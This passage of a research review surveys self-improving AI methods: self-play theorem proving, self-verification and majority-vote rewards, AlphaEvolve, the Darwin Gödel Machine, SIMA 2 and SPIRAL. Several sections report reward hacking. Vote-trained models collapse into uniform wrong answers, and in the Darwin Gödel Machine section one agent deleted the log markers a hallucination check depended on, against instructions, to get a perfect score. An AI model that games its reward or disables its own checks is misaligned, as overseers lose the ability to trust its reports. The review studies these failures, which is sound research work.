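| None beyond the starting model | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Training on self-generated tasks worked nearly as well as training on human-written ones in AppWorld, but the gap was wider in other environments. Using both gave the best results, although that model also trained for longer. In AppWorld, a proposer that wrote tasks without trying them reached 29.5 percent. Letting it act first raised this to 45.8 percent, and adding the intermediate steps raised it to 59.7 percent. People still built the environments and wrote the rules for deciding when two states match.

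### When the number of proved theorems keeps growing

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies when a proposer and a solver could keep making progress indefinitely. It treats all theorems as points in an infinite network, where two theorems are linked if every possible solver of a given type would have a similar chance of proving both. The proposer starts from a theorem that the solver can prove and picks a linked theorem at random. The solver has a reasonable chance of proving this one too, so a few attempts should produce a proof, which then becomes training data.

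The main result requires the network to be well connected. For any finite set of theorems, the number of lines leading out of the set must be at least 1/κ times the number of line-ends at theorems in the set, where κ is a constant. If the network were a single long chain, 1,000 neighbouring theorems would have only two lines leading out, so a random step from one of them would nearly always land on a theorem already in the set. In a network that branches everywhere, a large share of the lines lead to new theorems.

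Suppose that after each round of training, the solver is reliable on all but a fraction ε of the theorems it practises. Chen and Li prove that, with high probability, the number of theorems it can prove after t rounds is at least

constant × [(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

The guaranteed minimum grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). If κ is 2, the solver must be reliable on more than 87.5 percent of its practice theorems. At 95 percent, the minimum grows by about 18 percent per round and doubles in just over four rounds.

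The theorem assumes much of what was hard to achieve in the experiments. It assumes that every theorem the solver can prove has neighbours that are about as easy for the solver, so there is always something suitable to practise. It also assumes that training can always make the solver reliable on the next set of theorems, however many it has already learned.

Exponential growth also does not guarantee variety. A solver could prove exponentially many theorems that are all longer versions of the same arithmetic problem, much like the problems Bailey and colleagues' proposer produced after it collapsed. Chen and Li therefore suggest measuring progress by how many theorems lie within a few steps of something the solver can already prove. A solver that has proved theorems in several separate areas scores higher than one that has proved as many in a single area. They also design a proposer that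 chooses among neighbouring theorems to spread the solver's practice more widely.

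## Models that grade their own answers

A model that sets its own problems needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Absolute Zero checks answers by running code, which makes verification largely independent of the model. R-Zero and CPMöbius instead treat the solver's most common answer as correct, so verification depends almost entirely on the model itself.

| Verifier | What it checks | Dependence on the model in training |
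|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether every step follows from fixed rules | None |
| Test suite | Whether a program gives the expected outputs | None if people wrote the tests, some if the model did |
| Another model | Whether the answer looks right to a separate network | Indirect, because both may have learned the same mistakes |
| The model's own judgement | Whether the model accepts the answer on review | Strong, because the same parameters produce answer and verdict |
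| Agreement among answers | Whether the model usually gives this answer | Complete, because nothing examines the answer itself |

A proof checker stays equally reliable as the proofs get harder. The last two verifiers change whenever training changes the model, so training can raise the model's scores by changing how these verifiers grade. A model can also exploit flaws in an outside verifier, but training does not change that verifier.

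### When checking is easier than answering

A model's own judgement is useful for training only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap. They have a model answer many questions, keep only the answers that a verifier approves, and measure how much the accuracy rises:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

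Here f is the model that answers, g is the model that checks, and J is average accuracy. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time and approves 80 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64 percent of the kept answers are right, and the gap is 24 points above the original 40 percent. A model that approved right and wrong answers at the same rate would have no gap, however high that rate was.

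Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering added less than half a percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. They expected a large gap on Sudoku, since checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, but on four-by-four puzzles only the models with about 70 billion parameters gained anything. The largest Qwen-2 model went from 9 to 26 percent, while the smaller models could not check a grid reliably enough to benefit. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gain may appear at a different size in current ones.

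The gap also shrinks when models train on answers they have approved themselves. In experiments by Song and colleagues, it fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds of this training, at about the same rate for models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. Pass@k fell for large k, perhaps because the models rejected correct answers that they rarely gave.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports similar limits with newer models. In tests on logic puzzles, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did nearly as well as it did with correct labels, while the 1-billion version often changed right answers to wrong ones when it revised them. Three rounds of self-training raised the 4-billion version's score from 31.0 to 44.1 percent at pass@1, but only from 78.0 to 78.8 percent at pass@32, according to the paper's conference slides.

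Later work has also questioned whether the gap is a single thing. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) separate a factual gap (recognising a name but not recalling it) from a computational one (checking a proof but not finding it) and an aesthetic one (preferring better prose than one can write). When they taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. This seems to contradict the trivia result, but the gap usually closed once a model had seen a fact often enough. Davidson and colleagues also tested the models mainly with false answers that the researchers supplied, whereas Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own mistakes, which presumably seem most plausible to them.

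After the models were taught a new answer to an old question, they gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones when asked to check, so a model grading itself this way would reward obsolete answers.

Self-judgement can work when the check is easy for the model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The reward was the model's own judgement of whether its expression hit the target. Around step 200, the model began to exploit these judgements and they became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered while the model kept improving. An instruction-tuned version rose from just over 60 percent to over 80. He and colleagues class this reward as external because arithmetic has an objective answer. But the model does the arithmetic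 itself, so the reward is no more independent than what the fourth row of the table describes.

### Sharpening without a verifier

With a sound verifier, sharpening makes right answers more common. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define it for a model that has only itself to consult. Sharpening is then any process that moves the model towards the answers it rates most highly:

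sharpened answer to x ≈ the y that maximises r_self(y | x)

The self-reward r_self can be a verdict, a confidence score or, in the simplest case, the log probability the base model assigns to the whole answer. Under this definition, a wrong answer can receive the highest reward.

A model may need training to give its own most likely answer, because it writes one token at a time and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. After A, it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6 percent. After B, it continues the same way 90 percent of the time, so one complete answer has a probability of 36 percent. Picking the most likely token at each step leads to A and misses that answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely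 answer is computationally intractable in the worst case.

Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. This often beat choosing the most likely token at each step, across seven models and six tasks. Training on the kept answers then gave the model some of the benefit without the extra sampling. Coverage limits this method too, and the method works only if more probable answers are right more often than less probable ones. That is less likely on hard problems, and a similar method from Zhang and colleagues brought no consistent gain on the AIME.

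### Voting on the answer

Researchers often use majority voting as the self-reward. Take a question with two possible answers and three independent votes, each right with probability p. The majority is right if all three votes are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so voting raises accuracy from 60 to 64.8 percent. At p = 0.4 it gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so voting lowers accuracy from 40 to 35.2 percent. More votes strengthen both effects. With 15 votes, accuracy is about 79 percent at p = 0.6 and about 21 percent at p = 0.4.

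Voting works better when wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right number 30 percent of the time and no single wrong number more than 10 percent of the time, the right number will usually win the vote. Voting therefore helps in mathematics, where a wrong calculation can produce almost any number, but not when a common misconception leads most attempts to the same wrong answer.

Training on majority votes has the same effect. If five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other three are right, GRPO scores each wrong attempt about +0.77 and each right one about −1.29, so training makes the correct reasoning less likely. He and colleagues prove that if a model trains this way on a single problem and its majority answer never changes, it ends up always giving that answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already derived a similar result. When He and colleagues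 trained a model on 25 problems separately, using its confidence as the reward, only three answers switched between right and wrong, and on the other 22 problems the model became more confident in the answer it already favored.

### How vote rewards fail

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only votes among its own answers as the reward. The model attempted each problem 32 times and earned a reward for each attempt that matched its most common answer. They trained it separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on others. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with correct answers.

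The third and hardest set, DAPO, has about 17,400 problems. Accuracy on it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly 75 percent of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, then collapsed. At the same moment, agreement among the attempts jumped, pushing the reward to its highest level, because the model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

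A model rewarded for agreement among its attempts can earn full reward by always giving the same answer. This strategy is also hard to unlearn, because the model learns almost nothing from a group of attempts that all earn full reward.

A model can start giving wrong final answers while it is still able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a Qwen model, trained on votes, answering a chemistry question. The model correctly works out that the solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. On a physics question, it uses the right formula in its working but again answers 0, and both answers earned full reward.

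Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One was to test the model on 1 percent of DAPO with known answers to decide when to stop training. Others were to take the votes from the frozen starting model, whose answers don't shift with the policy, or to train only on the easiest third of the problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has a model answer each question in two wordings and uses the vote on one wording to grade the answers to the other, which kept training stable where ordinary voting collapsed. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalises overconfident answers and those with little agreement.

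He et al. doubt that tuning can remove the problem. They compared five rewards based on votes or confidence, and performance eventually fell in nearly every setting they tried. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding an answer's total probability produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

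The model collapsed when it trained on 512 or more problems, but with 32 or 128 it settled on an answer to each and stopped changing. It improved on other problems even after training on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong.

### Why wrong votes can still help

That last result makes sense only if training on one problem also affects the model's answers to others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains it by looking at whole batches. Each update changes parameters that every problem shares. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from other problems.

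Correct labels tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while mistaken votes on different problems push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to 100 times a single push, but a hundred in unrelated directions add up to only about 10 times. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels. Flipping 20 percent at random left the expected direction of the update essentially unchanged. Flipping the same share according to answer length reduced the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. When they flipped 31 percent this way, the update pointed away from the correct direction.

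They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes as rewards and tested it on 134 hard problems that were not in its training set. At the start, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the samples would produce. Training on votes can therefore help a model apply what it knows from one problem to another. It still learned more from correct labels. On a broader set of 500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-vote majority rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with vote rewards and to 84.5 percent with rewards based on correct labels.

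These runs were far shorter than the ones that collapsed. The explanation also suggests why longer runs fail. A model that answers 0 to every problem makes the same mistake each time, so its mistakes do not cancel.

### Grading practice problems instead

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) avoid grading answers to a hard programming problem by training the solver on easier related ones. A proposer writes each practice problem with a program that solves it. Running the program produces the expected outputs, and the system writes the final problem statement to fit what the program does. The solver attempts the original problem only after this training. One original problem was to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of a group of a given size that includes it. The practice problems included counting how many numbers in a list each divisor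 divides.

On hard problems from a programming benchmark, this method raised the share of correct submissions from Qwen3-8B by 35 percentage points when nothing was available to check them. Voting did slightly better when the right solution was already the most common one, but much worse when it was the second most common. The method gained almost nothing on problems that the starting model solved in at most 10 percent of attempts, and it needs a separate training run for every problem. A Python interpreter grades every practice problem, so the title's "scaling without a verifier" applies only to the original problem.

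*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang et al., 2026) extends self-play to a task that no program can fully check: spotting claims that a source document doesn't support. A generator writes unsupported claims, a detector tries to catch them, and each trains against the other. The generator's reward is highest when the detector catches its claims rarely but not never. The generator soon began writing claims that the source did support. The detector usually judged these claims supported, and the system counted those correct judgments as misses, which rewarded the generator and filled the detector's training data with wrong labels.

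Yang and colleagues therefore required each claim either to leave out the known correct answer or to name something absent from both the question and the document. The generator then produced empty answers and refusals, which pass the first test, so the team penalized those too. With these checks, small detectors matched or beat much more capable general models. Outside information entered through the detector's training on human-labelled examples before the loop began, and through the rules, which used known answers from an existing question set. Yang and colleagues nonetheless describe this as improvement without external supervision.

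### What a model can learn from itself

These results bear on an old objection, which is that a model cannot learn from itself anything it does not already contain. Its formal version is the data-processing inequality. If Z comes from Y without any further contact with X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let X be the facts of the world, Y a model's parameters, and Z its parameters after it has trained on its own answers and its own grades. Sampling adds randomness, but random numbers reveal nothing about the world. The trained model therefore can't contain more information about the world than it started with.

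On plain facts, a model that grades its own answers can at best make them more consistent. Davidson and colleagues asked recent models from OpenAI and Google for past winning lottery numbers, and the models could not reliably both state and check the numbers for any year from 2002 to 2024. Voting among a model's answers would not recover a number that never reached the model.

The thought experiment from Wei and colleagues' work on planted bugs, in which a person has only a Python interpreter to learn from, shows where the objection stops applying. The person can ask for the 10,000th prime number and get 104,729. This answer was not new in the sense of the inequality, because the definition of a prime had already fixed it, but the person could not have used it before. They can also type round(2.5), expect 3 and get 2, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. They could not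 have discovered this fact about the interpreter by thought alone. But they can't find out why a company's billing software rounds tax the way it does, because the reason lies in a law or a contract, not in Python.

Huang and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that self-improvement is computation, which turns knowledge that is hard to extract into knowledge the model can use. The prime number is an example. Under the inequality, a theorem counts as adding nothing to its axioms, however many years the proof took. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, but AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to learn to play well. In mathematics and programming, then, the objection rules out much less than it seems to. In practice, self-improvement is limited by whether the model computes correctly, and a model that checks its own work keeps any error it can't detect. This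 is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that their models stopped improving after two or three rounds.

The surprise about rounding supports a second reply, that an environment supplies information from outside the model. Once the loop includes the interpreter, it is no longer closed and the inequality no longer applies. The amount of outside information can be small, though. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so the correctness checks on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most about two-thirds of a megabyte, compared with 14.8 trillion tokens of text in pretraining. An interpreter that also returns outputs and error messages can supply more per attempt.

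Wei and colleagues conclude that a model can learn only so much from a fixed environment, so they moved to real software projects. They also point to SPICE, a 2025 method that bases self-play on a collection of documents and outperformed versions without one. In another use of existing text, suggested by He and colleagues, a model reasons about how a passage will continue and earns a reward if its prediction matches the real next words. The grade then comes from human-written text, but nobody has to mark the answer.

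## Exploring simulated worlds and the space of programs

Other researchers have looked for spaces to explore that are larger than existing software and documents. Some put agents into simulated three-dimensional worlds, while others search the space of computer programs, which can express almost any method or strategy.

These systems differ in where they keep their discoveries. In reinforcement learning, a successful attempt changes the model's weights (parameters), and the system can then discard the attempt. Other systems leave the weights unchanged and save the discovery itself, usually as a program in a growing archive that the model consults later. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved working code as skills and reused them in later tasks, while the GPT-4 model that wrote the code stayed the same.

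Updating a model's weights can help in situations that no stored program fits, but the training can damage older abilities. An archive keeps every program stored in it, people can read it, and a newer model can use it. However, adding programs to the archive doesn't make the underlying model more capable.

### Learning in an unfamiliar game

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model. The paper *SIMA 2* (2025) describes how the agent first learned from human play. Some players recorded their games and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other playing. The model learned to imitate these recordings, then trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks,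 most of which came from people.

Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2 percent of the automatically checked tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 percent. This is another case of the gap between knowing and doing that Sasso and colleagues saw in Atari games. After training, SIMA 2 performed nearly as well as human players in the games it had practised.

The self-improvement experiment took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in the training data. Each round has four steps:

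1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current situation and gives an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A second Gemini model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100, using written criteria that include completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and this new generation makes the next attempts.

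The team first compared generations of the agent on a fixed list of tasks. The original agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. Average scores rose steadily over successive generations until the agent scored above 50 on every task and its average exceeded that of experienced human players.

The same Gemini scorer supplied both the training signal and these results, so some of the gain may reflect learning what the scorer rewards. The comparison with people is especially weak, since they had not trained on its scores. A second test provides better evidence. The task setter chose practice tasks that focused on weak skills, such as using ASKA's unusual crafting menu. People then directed the trained agent through the early stages of the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

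The team also trained the agent in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces an interactive scene from a description or an image and updates it as the player acts. The agent practised in urban scenes, where its scores rose on nearly every task, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not practised in them. It had apparently learned some general navigation skills, though Gemini again assigned the scores and most of the tasks involved navigation. Genie 3 is itself a learned model, so an agent trained in its worlds could learn the model's mistakes. Javed's objection to simulators applies here, because someone has to notice when the simulated world is wrong.

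Google DeepMind's November 2025 announcement of *SIMA 2* acknowledges that the agent struggles with long tasks that require multi-step reasoning. Its memory is short because it has to respond quickly, and it still has difficulty with precise control and complex scenes. Game training also weakened other abilities. The agent scored 8.4 percent lower than the ordinary Gemini model in programming, 15.4 percent lower on AIME mathematics and 19.5 percent lower on difficult science questions. The paper calls this a minor regression, but losing nearly a fifth of the science score is a large drop. These figures cover only the training before self-improvement, which could add to the loss.

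### A language model as the source of variation

Evolutionary search for programs is much older than language models. It scores a population of programs, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores those and repeats. Older systems altered programs at random or by hand-written rules, and a random change to working code usually breaks it. Code edited by a language model usually runs, and the model can replace one whole algorithm with another in a single step. The search is still limited by the range of changes the model tends to write, because it will rarely try anything outside that range.

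A search that keeps only the highest scorer can get stuck near the first good solution it finds. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, avoids this by sorting solutions into niches and comparing each one only with others in its niche. A robot that hops on one leg is kept if it is the best hopper, even though walking robots are faster. But people have to choose the features that define the niches.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) leaves that choice to models. Its main test is a game in which a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower, more agile evader. GPT-4o writes the programs that control both sides. The system gives it some earlier programs and a match result, and prompts it to write something different. The system then finds the most similar programs in the archive and uses the model to judge whether the new one is novel. A novel program joins the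 archive, while any other replaces its nearest neighbour only if it plays better.

After 250 programs for each side, the archive included methods for tracking moving objects, planning by tree search and evolving a strategy during play. The best pursuer matched or beat the human-written ones, and the best evader matched a strong human-written one. This version explored a wide range of strategies and had the best combined score for variety and quality. However, statistical tests found no significant difference between the best programs of the different versions, and even a baseline that received no match results produced strong pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o already knew the relevant methods from textbooks and published code. In a second, text-based game, the versions that received feedback did far better than the baseline.

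### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies evolutionary search to open problems and practical engineering. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any version. The system picks a program from its archive, shows it to a Gemini model along with other past attempts, asks for an edit, and scores and stores the result. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) found that results were clearly worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time, so the archive helped more than repeated attempts alone.

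The evolved program often searches for the answer. In many of the mathematics problems, each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Early programs made large gains from poor starting points, and later ones specialised in refining constructions that were already good.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 existed, but they either worked only in special number systems or could not be reused on larger matrices. The reduction compounds on larger matrices because a program can split a matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, split each block again, and use 48 multiplications instead of 49 at every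 level. After ten levels, for a matrix with about a million rows, it needs about 19 percent fewer multiplications, since (48/49)^10 ≈ 0.81.

On more than 50 mathematics problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

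One engineering result was simple enough to write on a single line. Google's data centres have to choose a machine for each new job. If a machine runs out of processor time while it still has memory free, that memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve's rule computes c, the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m, the same fraction for memory:

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

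A job that would use half of a machine's processor capacity and half of its memory gets a priority of −3, while one that would use 80 percent of the processor capacity and 20 percent of the memory gets −5.25. The rule therefore favours machines where the job uses both resources evenly. It has recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources since the company adopted it. AlphaEvolve also shortened Gemini's training time by 1 percent, an early example of AI speeding up AI research.

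Later work has extended these results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to show that even approximate answers to some optimisation problems, including a form of the travelling salesman problem, are harder to compute than previously proved. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) studies how many ones a matrix can hold without a forbidden pattern, using an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The paper contrasts AlphaEvolve, which keeps the model's weights fixed, with TTT-Discover, which trains them on the target problem. Researchers can therefore also combine the two ways of storing discoveries.

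AlphaEvolve cannot change its evaluator, and writing a good one can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions.

### New algorithms or better settings

A record score does not show whether the search found a new idea or adjusted an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs, each 100 steps long, of four open-source systems of this kind on mathematics and programming problems. The most common type of edit changed numerical settings. Edits to a program's overall structure were less common but more likely to raise its score. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

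The researchers also took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and had an ordinary optimiser adjust their settings, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. Much of the later evolution had therefore been an inefficient way to tune numbers. The optimiser still relied on structures that evolution had found. AlphaEvolve also uses far more samples than these runs did, and its matrix method took 15 successive edits, several of which changed how the search worked.

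Some gains came from overfitting to the evaluator. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs for the programming problems on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a coding agent's own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the system tests each change instead.

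The agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, including its tools, instructions and working procedure. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from the archive. That agent studies records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

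The system favours agents that score well and have produced few successors. In a simplified version, the chance of selection is proportional to

score ÷ (1 + number of successors)

An agent that solves 30 percent of tasks and has no successors is then six times as likely to be picked as one that solves 50 percent and has nine. This helps the search recover from bad steps. In the main run, two ancestors of the final agent scored worse than their parents.

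The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its successors could edit files more precisely and make several attempts at a task, then have a model choose the best attempt.

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with the original model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The same test and agents, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
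| The same test and agents, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with an agent evolved on it | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with an agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with an agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Polyglot is a set of programming tasks in several languages. The Polyglot agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used to select it and 30.7 percent on the full set. Picking the best of many agents on a small test tends to exaggerate the chosen agent's ability, so the 50 percent on SWE-bench, which also comes from a subset, may be somewhat high too. The transfer results are more convincing, especially the improvement with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search never used that model.

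Zhang and colleagues also tested whether both parts of the design mattered. When the first agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvement harder. The full method did better than either of these versions.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, such as a test program. The check for false claims relied on special markers in the agent's log. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This kept the check from detecting false claims but did not prevent the agent from making them. Because the archive records every code change, people can trace a trick like this to the agent that introduced it.

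The system could not change its language model, its benchmark or the rules for choosing parents. Later projects relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the success of its descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that modifies them.

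### Judging what is interesting

Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. An AlphaEvolve run on one problem cannot meet this definition forever, because its score stops rising once it finds the best possible answer. The Darwin Gödel Machine has the same limitation because its benchmark is fixed. SIMA 2 comes closer in principle, since its task setter can keep inventing goals and Genie 3 can keep producing worlds, but its published experiments ran for a limited number of rounds.

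A system that invents endless goals needs a way to choose among them. It can pick the tasks on which the agent is improving fastest, but countless learnable tasks would interest nobody, such as collecting six pieces of wood after learning to collect five. OMNI, a 2023 method by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, also uses a language model to judge which new tasks would be interesting, given what the agent can already do. The agent then practises tasks that are both interesting and learnable. In simple simulated worlds, this worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. However, the researchers had padded the task lists with repetitive variants, which clearly favoured a method that filters out tasks people would find boring. A follow-up, OMNI-EPIC, also has the model write the code for new environments.

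OMNI relies on human notions of interestingness, which is its main weakness as a way to find what people would overlook. A model that learned what is interesting from human writing will probably overlook the same things as the people who wrote it. *Foundation Model Self-Play* has the same weakness, and its archive was full of textbook methods.

AlphaEvolve found improvements that experts had missed, including a one-line scheduling rule and a multiplication method that had gone undiscovered for 56 years. In both cases a numerical evaluator identified the improvement, so the discovery didn't depend on a model first rating the idea as interesting. The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept the low-scoring ancestors of its best agent without such a rating. These examples suggest that overlooked ideas survive when a system can test them easily and keeps some that look unpromising.

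That is harder with goals than with solutions, because no evaluator can score how useful a goal will eventually be. Asking a model to judge old ideas that people once dismissed would not be a fair test, since its training text probably reveals which ones succeeded. A fairer test would run two archives with the same evaluator and computing budget, one keeping the entries that a model rated interesting and the other keeping the same number at random. If the random archive produced more of the later breakthroughs, the model would be discarding useful ideas.

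## Whether gains spread beyond tasks with checkable answers

The fourth claim is that practice on checkable problems also makes a model better at work no program can grade, such as giving advice or choosing which experiment to run.

Almost any improvement could be called "general" unless the claim comes with a test. For example, researchers could train one of two copies of a model on its own attempts at checkable problems. People would then compare the copies' work on tasks that neither had practised and no program can grade, without knowing which copy produced which work. If they preferred the trained copy's work, the gains would have spread.

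Absolute Zero's training on code also improved its mathematics, but both subjects have checkable answers. Such transfer is a weaker result than transfer to tasks without checkable answers, because the model may only have learned to work more carefully towards a definite answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, got much better at mathematics but stayed weak at writing.

### From simple games to mathematics

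*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game, then tested them on academic questions. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the two sides had opposed goals, unlike a proposer and solver.

Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win from that side deserves less credit. The training therefore adjusted each reward by subtracting the running average for that role in that game. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its results on reasoning tests fell.

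The table gives average scores on eight tests. The middle column is for models that imitated 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

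The choice of opponent also mattered. Training collapsed against an opponent that played random moves. Training against a fixed Gemini model helped at first, but the gains levelled off as the learner's win rate against it rose from zero to 62.5 percent. In self-play, the learner kept winning about half its games against recent versions of itself, so it always had more to learn.

Liu and colleagues think the models carried over habits of reasoning from the games to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the transcripts, and it found case-by-case analysis in 72 percent of games late in training and 71 percent of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78 percent of games and 28 percent of solutions.

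The gains were much smaller for models that had already been through post-training, at 2.0 points for the Llama model and 1.4 for the one that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Self-play may therefore have brought out much the same abilities as ordinary post-training. The game results also suggest this. Against a Gemini model, the base model won 18.7 percent of games on average and the self-play model won 59.5 percent, but the ordinary instruction-following version won 57.6 percent without self-play.

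SPIRAL is still good evidence of transfer, because its controls separate the effect of self-play from the effect of merely seeing the games. But six of the eight tests are in mathematics and the other two are multiple-choice, so a program can grade all of them.

### How far mathematics has gone

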